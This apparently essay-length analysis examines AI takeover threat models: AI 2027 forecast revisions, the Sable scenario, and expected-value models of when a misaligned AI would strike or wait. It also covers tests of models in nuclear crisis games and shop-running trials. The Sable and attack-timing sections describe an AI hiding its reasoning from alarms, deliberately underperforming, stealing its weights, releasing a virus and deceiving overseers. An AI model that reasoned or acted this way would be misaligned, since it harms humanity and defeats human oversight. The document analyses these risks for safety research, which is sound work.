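When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for the scenario, but they were not confident it would happen then. The most likely year can differ from the median, which is the date by which a forecaster gives even odds. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative chance passes 50 percent only in 2029. Kokotajlo later wished he had listened to a colleague who suggested the title *AI 2028*.

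AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the two main forecasters' medians for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
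| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress during the scenario's first year had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the best AI scored 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, by mid-2025, but the real figure was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. By July 2026, further data had raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75 percent.

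By then the forecasts had begun to move back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

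Their November revision was much larger. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

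All of them now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The scenario places these two milestones in August and December 2027, so the forecast is again close to the original dates after a long period away from them.

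In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to the second forecast. He points out that METR measured how far AI speeds up AI research, which doesn't show whether AI will soon excel at everything else. People who expect a longer wait usually argue that AI will lack data from other fields, and METR's report doesn't address that argument. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. His first point matters particularly for takeover, because Agent-5 has to be good at politics and military production as well as at designing its successor.

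The median forecast moved by almost three years and then most of the way back within nineteen months, so it is a poor guide to any particular year. Other forecasters did no better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated the previous 18 months of progress.

Errors of this size would have ruined Moltke's campaign, because he could not take back the declaration of war if France held out longer than planned, whereas a forecaster can publish a new date. Suppose a country needs four years to fit its buildings with filters. If it expects a takeover in 2027 and starts in 2025, it finishes in 2029, too late for a takeover in 2027 but in time for one in 2030. If it expects a takeover in 2035 and starts in 2031, it has no protection from anything that happens sooner.

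A forecast date that is too early does harm, because people stop listening. In AI 2027, AI safety researchers are mocked by 2028 after predicting a series of disasters that did not happen. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median from the new one. The complaint was fair, but the group had put a year in its title and should have expected readers to remember it.

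AI 2027 does rely on some precise timing, but its outcome depends more on the intervals between events, especially OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent, than on the year. If everything happened three years later, the committee would face the same decision. If DeepCent were a year behind instead, the members who feared China would have much less reason to continue, and the vote might go the other way. The speed of progress also affects these intervals. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the climb from automated programming to superintelligence would take about eighteen months instead of a year, giving OpenBrain's researchers 50 percent more time to investigate Agent-4. They would lose that extra time if the acceleration of late 2026 continues.

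Buterin acknowledged that his argument gets stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, and under some forecasts there is now very little time to build his defences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within six to twelve months. Few buildings would have new filters by then, but the AI would also lack its robot factories and would still depend on people to run the power stations and repair the data centres. An AI that took control that soon would have to keep most of humanity alive and working for it for at least some years, and would have to keep deceiving or coercing people throughout.

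## Whether an AI would wait until it could win

An AI that seized power before it had its own factories would still need people to keep its data centres running, so it might do better to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, imagine a patient AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A superhuman planner that waited until it was almost sure to win would avoid the errors of 1914, because an attacker with a big enough lead can win even if its opponent is resourceful, a step runs late or its first move fails. This argument fails if something forces the AI to act early, as the growth of the Russian army seemed to force Germany.

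### The story of Sable

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts the book's story of Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic. Galvanic tests Sable overnight on hard mathematics, using 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI systems) for sixteen hours. Sable's thinking drifts into a form that Galvanic's alarms cannot read, and Sable concludes that it could achieve more without its restrictions. It knows that Galvanic will use the night's successes to train it further, so it repeats certain thoughts while it solves the problems, and the training builds those thoughts into every later copy.

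Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but chooses not to because "that would earn Sable more attention than it wants" (quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

Galvanic's customers start running copies of Sable, and the copies begin to cooperate. They steal Sable's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run a copy on 2,000 GPUs that nobody monitors. Over the next two months, Sable befriends lonely people, runs scams and takes remote jobs under false identities. It also tries to get into biological laboratories in several ways at once, by bribing researchers, funding questionable laboratories abroad, and promoting laboratory software and robots that an AI could control.

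Having several routes makes a plan less fragile. If each of four routes had an independent 40 percent chance of working, at least one would work 87 percent of the time. But each attempt could also expose Sable. If each carried an independent 10 percent risk of doing so, the overall risk would be 34 percent. Sable's plan therefore depends less on a timetable than Moltke's did, and more on people not looking closely.

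After another three months, Sable's main worry is rival AIs. It sabotages other companies' projects but cannot reach some military laboratories, whose networks have no outside connection. It still needs people, so it arranges the release of a virus that will let it choose whom to save. The infection feels like a mild cold and causes twelve kinds of cancer about a month later. Sable-mini, a smaller model that Sable secretly designed, can work out a cure for each patient, so people give it every GPU in the world. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots gradually take over the work of the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands itself well enough to redesign itself without changing its goals. It then becomes a superintelligence, and humanity dies out.

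Sable attacks while it still needs people, because a rival might appear, so it is less patient than the argument for waiting suggests. The virus is a clever choice because it makes the victims depend on Sable. But people could still have shut down the data centres at that stage if they had known who was responsible.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) finds their ignorance hard to believe. Galvanic does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules on AI, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. As in *AI 2027*, people fight hard but against the wrong opponent.

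Yudkowsky and Soares firmly predict only the ending of their story and do not defend its details. On the book's website, they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible story. *Why did you pick this setup?* describes other ways to reach the same end. In one of them, AI spreads through the economy without any breakthrough, and people patch its faults as they appear. Then, "on some Tuesday", AIs acting together become able to push humanity aside.

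### Foolish wars and modest goals

Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 online discussion that an AI that could still lose would wait, hiding its aims and improving its position. Even with a 90 percent chance of winning, it would hold out for 99 percent, and it would attack only when further delay would do it more harm than good. He allowed that an AI might try to escape early if it expected its developers to erase and replace it.

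A LessWrong reviewer of the book, who has a background in national security, thought this exception might be the normal case. The reviewer asked why there wouldn't be a period when an AI might be able to kill everyone but might also lose. Such an AI would be roughly as clever as a person, and people often start wars when they would do better to wait. If it also wanted to keep its goals, it might have to attack before the next round of training changed them.

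One reply was that people who start wars can rarely count on growing stronger than their enemies, whereas an AI can. This is true of AI in general, but a particular system can't count on it, because next year's stronger AI will usually be a new model, perhaps with different goals, and developers may have retired the old one by then. Sable has the same difficulty because it cannot safely redesign itself for three years and has to grow by gathering money, copies and influence instead. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that developers now often retrain and replace models, and that a model expecting this may make clumsy or partial takeover attempts before it is ready.

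Another commenter argued that AIs will probably care much more about the near future than the distant one, as most people do. Such an AI might rebel as soon as it saw a fair chance of something modest, such as a quiet life on a virtual farm, rather than wait years for a chance at the whole galaxy. Hiding on a few rented computers is far easier than conquering the world, so AIs with modest goals should cause trouble long before any AI could kill everyone.

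Defenders of the book can answer that impatient AIs are not the ones to fear. But the commenter was arguing about what evidence to expect if developers are as bad at setting an AI's goals as Yudkowsky thinks. Some of the resulting AIs should be impatient, and people should see them misbehave early.

The reviewer concluded from this that if an AI could plausibly start and win a war but does nothing hostile, there is a fair chance that it is harmless. That chance depends on how likely a hostile AI would be to wait, so a peaceful record is reassuring only to people who already doubt that it would. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that such an AI is hostile. If 60 percent of hostile AIs would have attacked by now, a peaceful record lowers the estimate to 29 percent. If 5 percent would have, the estimate falls only to 49 percent.

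### When attacking early makes sense

A simple model shows when waiting pays. Suppose that an AI wants to take over and considers a failed attack no worse than never attacking at all. It has a chance p_now of winning if it attacks today, and a chance p_later if it waits until it is stronger. There is also a probability r that its developers will replace it, retrain it or discover its plans before it can act. It should attack today if

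p_now > (1 − r) × p_later

Suppose an AI's chance of winning is 20 percent today and would be 90 percent later. If there is a 50 percent chance that it would be stopped before then, waiting gives it a 45 percent chance of winning overall, so it waits. It attacks today only if the chance of being stopped is above about 78 percent.

Whether r gets that high depends partly on how long the AI has to wait. If it needs two years to become strong enough, a risk of just over 6 percent a month compounds to 0.78. If it needs only six months, the risk would have to be about 22 percent a month to reach the same level. Fast progress therefore makes waiting more attractive, provided the progress strengthens the AI itself.

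Replacement also matters less if the new model has the same goals. Suppose an AI is 90 percent certain that its developers will replace it, but gives even odds that its successor will share its goals and carry on its plan. The effective value of r is then 0.45, and the AI should wait. Bostrom's AI reasons the same way when it lets its developers shut it down for the sake of a like-minded successor.

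Impatience has the opposite effect. An AI that discounts the future by 40 percent a year values a victory in two years at 36 percent of a victory today. Even if r is only 0.5, waiting is worth 0.16 to it (0.36 × 0.45), less than the 0.2 it gets from attacking now.

None of these AIs is making a mistake. Better planning raises an AI's chances of success now (p_now) and later (p_later) and makes its estimates of them more accurate, but a perfectly rational AI may still choose an attack that has an 80% chance of failing.

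### What the AI would give up by attacking

The model so far assumes that a peaceful existence is worth nothing to the AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith does not assume this in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). In his framework, an AI must first be able to make plans and carry them out, and must care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. Someone who wants coffee within five minutes gains nothing from conquering the world if that takes longer.

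If the AI meets these conditions, its choice depends on five things, according to Carlsmith: how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option, how much it wants the power it could win, how likely it is to succeed, how much it would dislike failing, and how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.

In a 2025 version of the framework, Carlsmith imagines an employee who could hack her company's payment system to steal $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. She may decide against it because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, doesn't want to live in hiding or is afraid of being caught. No single motive has to be enough to stop her if together they outweigh the money.

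The same calculation applies to an AI. Suppose it values control of the world at 100 points, a peaceful existence at 30 and a failed attack at −50, and that its objection to lying and killing lowers the value of success by 20 points, to 80. The AI should then attack only if its chance of winning is above 62 percent. If it had no such objection and valued failure at zero, a chance of just over 30 percent would be enough.

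Adding a peaceful option to the waiting model has a less comfortable result. Score a successful takeover as 1 and a failed one as 0, and suppose that the AI gets the full value of peace even if its developers eventually replace it. With the same odds as before, it chooses as follows:

| Value of peace to the AI | Attacks today, at 20 percent odds | Attacks later, at 90 percent odds |
|---|---|---|
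| 0 | if r is above 0.78 | yes |
| 0.1 | if r is above 0.88 | yes |
| 0.3 | never | yes |
| 0.95 | never | no |

An AI that is only moderately content has no reason to make a desperate early attack, but like the patient AI that Yudkowsky fears, it still attacks once it is strong. To prevent the later attack, people would have to make peace worth more than 0.9 to the AI or keep its chance of winning from ever getting that high. If peace is worth 0.3 and strict security keeps its chance of winning at 25 percent, it never has a reason to attack.

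Carlsmith calls these two approaches motivation control, or shaping what an AI wants, and option control, or shaping what it can do. He thinks researchers have concentrated too much on extreme versions of each, such as an AI people could trust with any amount of power or a prison that would hold any AI. Societies prevent most crime with an imperfect mixture of the two, for example by making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

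He also explains why these trade-offs got so little attention in older arguments about AI takeover. Bostrom and Yudkowsky usually imagined an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI would hardly need to worry about failure, and it could find a route that avoided anything it objected to. Even a slight wish for power would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom's example is an AI told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith replies that this makes sense only if the AI would give up almost nothing by taking over. A person who wanted a paperclip and a week with their family would not spend a month away conquering the world to make sure they had the paperclip.

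People disagree about how much an AI would value peace. Matthew Barnett, replying to Carlsmith, argued that seizing power by force has greater drawbacks than gaining it lawfully. He added that people's values differ too, yet violent takeovers are much rarer than they would be if differing values were enough to cause them. A commenter on the same framework guessed that an AI would place almost no value on peace because its values would hardly overlap with ours. In that case, the simple model is right. If Barnett is right, an AI might still end up with most of the world's wealth, but it would not need a decisive first move.

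### What people would learn from a failed attack

An attack with a 20 percent chance of success would probably fail, and its victims would then know they had an enemy. Researchers call such an event a warning shot. The LessWrong reviewer thought that winning a war against an AI might finally give governments the will to stop AI development.

Defenders of the book replied that people would still not know how to build a safe AI, and that whatever had beaten the weaker AI might not work on a stronger one. Both sides can be right. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone will build a superintelligence and a 50 percent chance that it will then take over, which makes the overall risk 40 percent. If a failed attack frightened governments enough to cut the chance of anyone building one to 30 percent, the overall risk would fall to 15 percent, even though a superintelligence would be just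 as dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would react so well. They write in *Will there be warning shots?* that "superintelligences don't give warning shots," so any warning would come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could argue that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

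They also point to Covid-19. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, but the possibility should have been enough to end the riskiest research on viruses, which was continuing largely unhindered in August 2025.

Learning from an accident also requires finding out what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and changed the spacecraft. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI developers can rarely do this and instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that a young AI might plot openly at first, then stop when it realised that its developers were watching. The developers would then mistakenly conclude that the retraining had worked.

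*Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly none of them would produce an adequate response. Covid-19 partly supports this. Governments closed schools and borders within weeks, but did much less to guard against the next pandemic.

Even a quick response might come too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which an AI openly turned against people. The players, who included former government officials, had every server in the world unplugged, but this took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers, and most of the players agreed that it would probably find a way to win.

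That was their opinion, which the game could not prove. A hidden AI on a few computers would have little money or computing power, and billions of people would be looking for it. The delay is the more useful finding, because governments could shorten it. If they had rehearsed a shutdown and could complete it in days, an AI that attacked early would have much less time to escape.

### One AI or many, and how fast they improve

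An AI that expected its chances of winning to get worse would be in much the same position as the German generals who feared Russia's rearmament. Its intelligence would keep it from starting a war by mistake, but would not stop it from attacking before its chances disappeared.

An AI would have a stronger reason to attack than Germany had in one respect, because AI companies routinely retire their models and often announce the date, while German leaders had to guess whether a war with Russia would ever come. But an AI might have a successor that shared its goals, which would weaken its reason to attack, whereas Germany could not hope that a victorious Russia would carry on German policy.

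The number of AIs therefore matters. *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares need a sudden leap to a single superintelligence, because if several AIs became more capable over several years, people would have many chances to catch them plotting. Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not depend on a sudden leap.

Collier is right about the waiting argument, at least. With several AIs, each has to fear that a rival will act first or that its own developers will replace it with something better. That raises r for all of them. Some will also misjudge their chances. If 20 separately trained AIs each had a 5 percent chance of attacking too soon, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did. The first to attack would probably be one that badly overrated its chances, so its attack would be more likely than most to fail. (Twenty copies of the same model would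 not give people the same protection, because they would tend to make the same choice.)

Rivalry between the AIs would not help if they made a deal. A group that could divide the world between its members would risk less by waiting and have a better chance of winning when it acted. Carlsmith considers this a serious danger, because he expects people to need powerful AIs to guard other powerful AIs. But he points out that by the time the first superintelligence arrives, weaker AIs will have spent some time improving security, and some of them may be monitoring the system that replaces them.

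The faster AI progresses, the less time people have to catch an impatient AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a true superintelligence would defeat us, and compares our plans for containing one to five-year-olds' plans for locking a parent in a bedroom. But it calls the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight the weakest part of the book it reviews. If reaching superintelligence takes years, many models will be strong enough to do damage but too weak to be sure of winning, and each will have to choose between attacking and waiting. If it takes weeks, there may be only one such model, and it will not have to wait long before it can be sure of winning.

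An AI could be the patient attacker the book describes, but only if it cares about the distant future, wants more than people would ever give it, and expects to grow stronger, or to have successors that share its goals, before a rival or its own developers get in the way. An AI that meets only some of these conditions may attack early and lose, or never attack. Nobody can yet measure most of these conditions in a real AI, but researchers can at least observe how current models play a losing position when time is running out.

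## How AI models behave as strategists in tests

The fullest record of how AI models play when time is running out comes from simulated nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran and described in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

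One of the invented countries has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a far larger army. Seven scenarios give them something to fight over, such as the last deposits of a rare mineral. On each turn, both players choose at the same time from 30 actions, which range from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The players see only descriptions of the actions, but the game gives each one a hidden number between −95 and 1,000. The player who chooses the more forceful action usually gains territory, and a big enough gain ends the game.

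Each turn has three stages. A model first assesses the situation, its opponent and its own judgement. It then predicts the opponent's next action. Finally, it announces an action and chooses the one it will actually take, which may be different. It also explains how its choice fits its prediction. The model writes its reasoning before it decides, although this doesn't prove the reasoning caused the decision. Payne collected about 780,000 words this way.

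When a model chooses nuclear signalling or anything more forceful, the game has a 5 to 15 percent chance of substituting an action one to three steps higher. The game tells only that model, not its opponent, that the change was an accident.

### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns at the latest, and whoever held more territory then won. The models' records against one another (wins–losses) were very different in the two kinds of game:

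| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept predicting that its opponents would show restraint, and held back itself even as it lost ground. In one game it wrote that its awareness of this problem was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms", but it kept playing the same way. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, so its restraint was a mistake only against less restrained opponents.

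In every game with a deadline, the same model chose a nuclear strike or something higher on the list. It was behind on the last turn of the contest for minerals, and wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then used one and won.

Luck is a poor explanation for this change. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, all of them games with deadlines. If the wins had been spread at random, the chance of none occurring in the four games without a deadline would be 3 percent. But the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming in other ways. In one, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would mean the end of their government. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

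GPT-5.2 may have been reasoning well. Under the rules, a narrow loss counts the same as losing a nuclear war, so a player who is behind on the last turn should gamble. An AI that expects its developers to replace it and sees nothing to lose by failing faces the same choice, so a model's good behaviour in a hundred tests without a deadline is weak evidence of how it would behave in that position.

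Some restraint remained under the deadline. Two of GPT-5.2's games reached all-out nuclear war, but both times the model had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario that rewarded striking first.

### How well they read each other

Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Between half and two-thirds of the predictions came within 50 points of what the opponent did, but that is a loose standard because the hidden numbers at the lower end are close together. A model that predicted a formal protest (3) when its opponent sent troops across the border (50) would still have met it.

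Some of the worst errors came near the end of a game. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a possible sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real attack, but predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose the last step before all-out war, and an accident escalated this to all-out war.

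This is the closest parallel to 1914 in the tournament. Schlieffen's staff had set aside the danger from the French railways in the same way. The German officers had a professional interest in attacking, which Gemini presumably lacked, so the same failure can evidently have more than one cause.

Payne compares GPT-5.2's optimism to that of leaders before the First World War, who underestimated their opponents' resolve. The comparison is only partly right, because those leaders attacked and GPT-5.2 held back. GPT-5.2 also assumed its opponents would be passive, but this made it a bad defender rather than a reckless attacker. Claude, the most successful attacker, showed almost no bias on average, but when it did underestimate an opponent, it was off by 172 points.

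Sometimes the opponents really did fail to adapt. Claude did roughly what it had announced in 84 percent of its low-level moves, but went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of its more forceful ones. Its opponents could see this in their records of recent turns and didn't adjust. An attacker who counted on them to learn slowly would have been right. (The game allowed bluffing, so Claude's deception shows skill at it rather than a hidden goal.)

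Opening moves had little effect on who won. Every match cast one side as the aggressor, and that side won 10 of the 18 games between different models. A fair coin would produce at least that many wins 41 percent of the time. The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games overall. When a model chose a nuclear strike or a more escalatory action and the game continued, the opponent backed down in only 4 of 28 cases. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly.

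### Friction without mud

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The models reasoned about them intelligently. Claude wrote that an accident might have exposed its reluctance to deliberately escalate, and GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its own might usefully make it look unpredictable. But no model told its opponent that an action was an accident, although the game's design gave it the chance to consider doing so. The opponents attributed these accidents to bad character, a mistake that people also make.

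Clausewitz also wrote about the "culminating point", after which an attacker who keeps advancing grows weaker than the defender. The German army was near that point at the Marne. In the tests, the models usually kept going, but Claude occasionally stopped. In one game, when it was well ahead, it chose to hold its gains with conventional forces and avoid the risks of nuclear signalling.

The rules gave the models little reason to do anything else. Fighting wears down both armies, but advancing never takes an army farther from its railheads or leaves its horses hungry. Accidents only make actions more forceful, and forceful actions win territory, so an accident usually helped the player who had it. Orders are never late, and bridges are never down. The tournament is therefore good evidence on how models handle misunderstandings, but it can't test whether they would write a plan that depends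 on everything happening on time.

### Plans that promise a quick victory

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested what makes a model more likely to choose war. He wrote five scenarios modelled on recent conflicts, in which advisers present a leader with a plan to succeed within days or weeks, such as by seizing the enemy's capital within ten days. He varied seven facts between a high and a low level, including the chance of a quick victory, public support, expected deaths and whether the opportunity would soon close, which gave 128 versions of each scenario. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model with modest capabilities for 2025, answered each version 100 times with a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

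Its average score was 35. High public support raised the score by about 26 points, and raising the chance of victory from at most 30 percent to at least 70 percent added 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, with civilian deaths having the smallest effect. Other models mostly responded to the same two factors, but their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose score for willingness to invade was oddly lower when victory was more likely.

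The models did not write these plans, and every scenario included one, so the experiment can't show whether the promise of a short war made them more likely to choose war. The models also had no chance to question the advisers' estimate. Moltke's problem in 1914 was more to judge whether his staff's figures were reliable than to decide how to respond to a 70 percent chance.

A closing window of opportunity had little effect on GPT-4o mini in most scenarios, though the more capable models gave it more weight. This seems to conflict with Payne's results, but Payne told losing players exactly what would happen if they missed the deadline, whereas Chupilkin told the models only that the opportunity was "closing soon". A leader who does not know how much waiting will weaken their position has no strong reason to hurry.

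Newer evidence suggests that alarming language alone does not greatly change a model's advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to advise governments in 151 nuclear scenarios. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased GPT-5.2's recommendations of nuclear threats or attacks by only 4 percentage points. The test had no winners or losers, so models were not penalized for restraint.

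Jensen and colleagues also found that a model often gave different answers to the same question. They asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this inconsistency comes from a setting that adds randomness to models' answers, and an AI could reduce it by using the most common answer from several runs. Without a remedy like this, copies of one AI acting in different places might each choose a different plan, which would be a new source of friction.

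*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each successive moment. At first the models predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly, but as news came in, their predictions shifted towards escalation and exhaustion. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many parties. The German General Staff had similar strengths and weaknesses, running its own trains very well but misjudging Belgium and Britain.

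### A shopkeeper whom people tried to fool

These tests all took place on paper, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), run with help from Andon Labs, put a model in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

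Anthropic described a second round in December 2025, with newer models and better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Claudius was still easy to fool. An employee convinced it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that a human employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at less than the minimum wage.

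The AI manager was supposed to prevent such mistakes, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that the two ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots. An AI that relied on copies of itself to check a secret plan would have the same problem.

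Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also quickly manipulated an AI running a vending machine in their newsroom, according to *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026). By June 2026 a later agent was much harder to trick. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 people at *Fortune* tried to break Vendo, an agent buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper claiming that a request had official approval.

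Vendo failed in a different way. When dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. The head of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. He has a business to promote, but this admission does not help him promote it. A takeover would also involve many tasks at once, and a planner that relies on its own false records cannot tell which steps have failed.

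The shop tests support Adam Elkus's argument that people would mislead a machine as readily as they mislead each other, though each round supports it less strongly. Anthropic suspects many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which made it behave like a friend rather than a trader. A misaligned AI might not share that weakness, but it would still have to deal with people who lied to it, and it could not ask Anthropic to step in when a customer took over the company.

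### Forecasting

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. The patient AI that waits until it is almost sure of winning needs good calibration, or it may attack too soon. Small errors compound over a long plan. If an AI gives each of six steps a 95 percent chance of success and the true figure is 85 percent, it will think the plan has a 74 percent chance of success when the true chance is 38 percent.

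In 2025, models were still poor at forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a study by Nel that found that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. They mostly did worse than a forecaster who looked only at how often such events happen.

The best AI systems have improved quickly since then. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters on the site Metaculus with a team of ten human professionals. A score of zero means a tie. The AI team scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance, but four of the professionals still beat every individual AI. In 2025, de Neufville doubted that AI could compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*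 (2026), he now thinks it is close, though he also works with an AI forecasting company.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline. ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price on questions it takes from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters tested had scored worse than that price and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters had not reliably beaten it either, so a tie with them on these questions may show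 little more than that both groups knew when to keep the market price as their forecast.

AI models that estimate probabilities well don't necessarily make good decisions. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four leading models predict and bet on all 104 matches. It scored them on how accurate their probabilities were, whether their bets made money and how well they identified their own errors, and found that doing well on one measure did not mean doing well on the others.

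General overconfidence is therefore becoming a weaker reason to expect an AI to repeat the 1914 planners' mistakes. But a model's bets on football don't affect how the teams play. Moltke had to predict how people would respond to his own attack, which was unlike anything they had seen before, and an AI planning a takeover would face the same problem. Payne's games come closer to testing this, and the models' forecasts in them failed at some of the most important moments.

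### Actors, readers and better players

The models in Payne's games were playing assigned roles. He describes one leader as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini later called its own "'intuitive with bravado' style" a deliberate tool. When Claude argued that a rising power had to act at once, it cited the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. These passages show that a model can follow the role and scenario it is given, but not that it would think this way about its own future.

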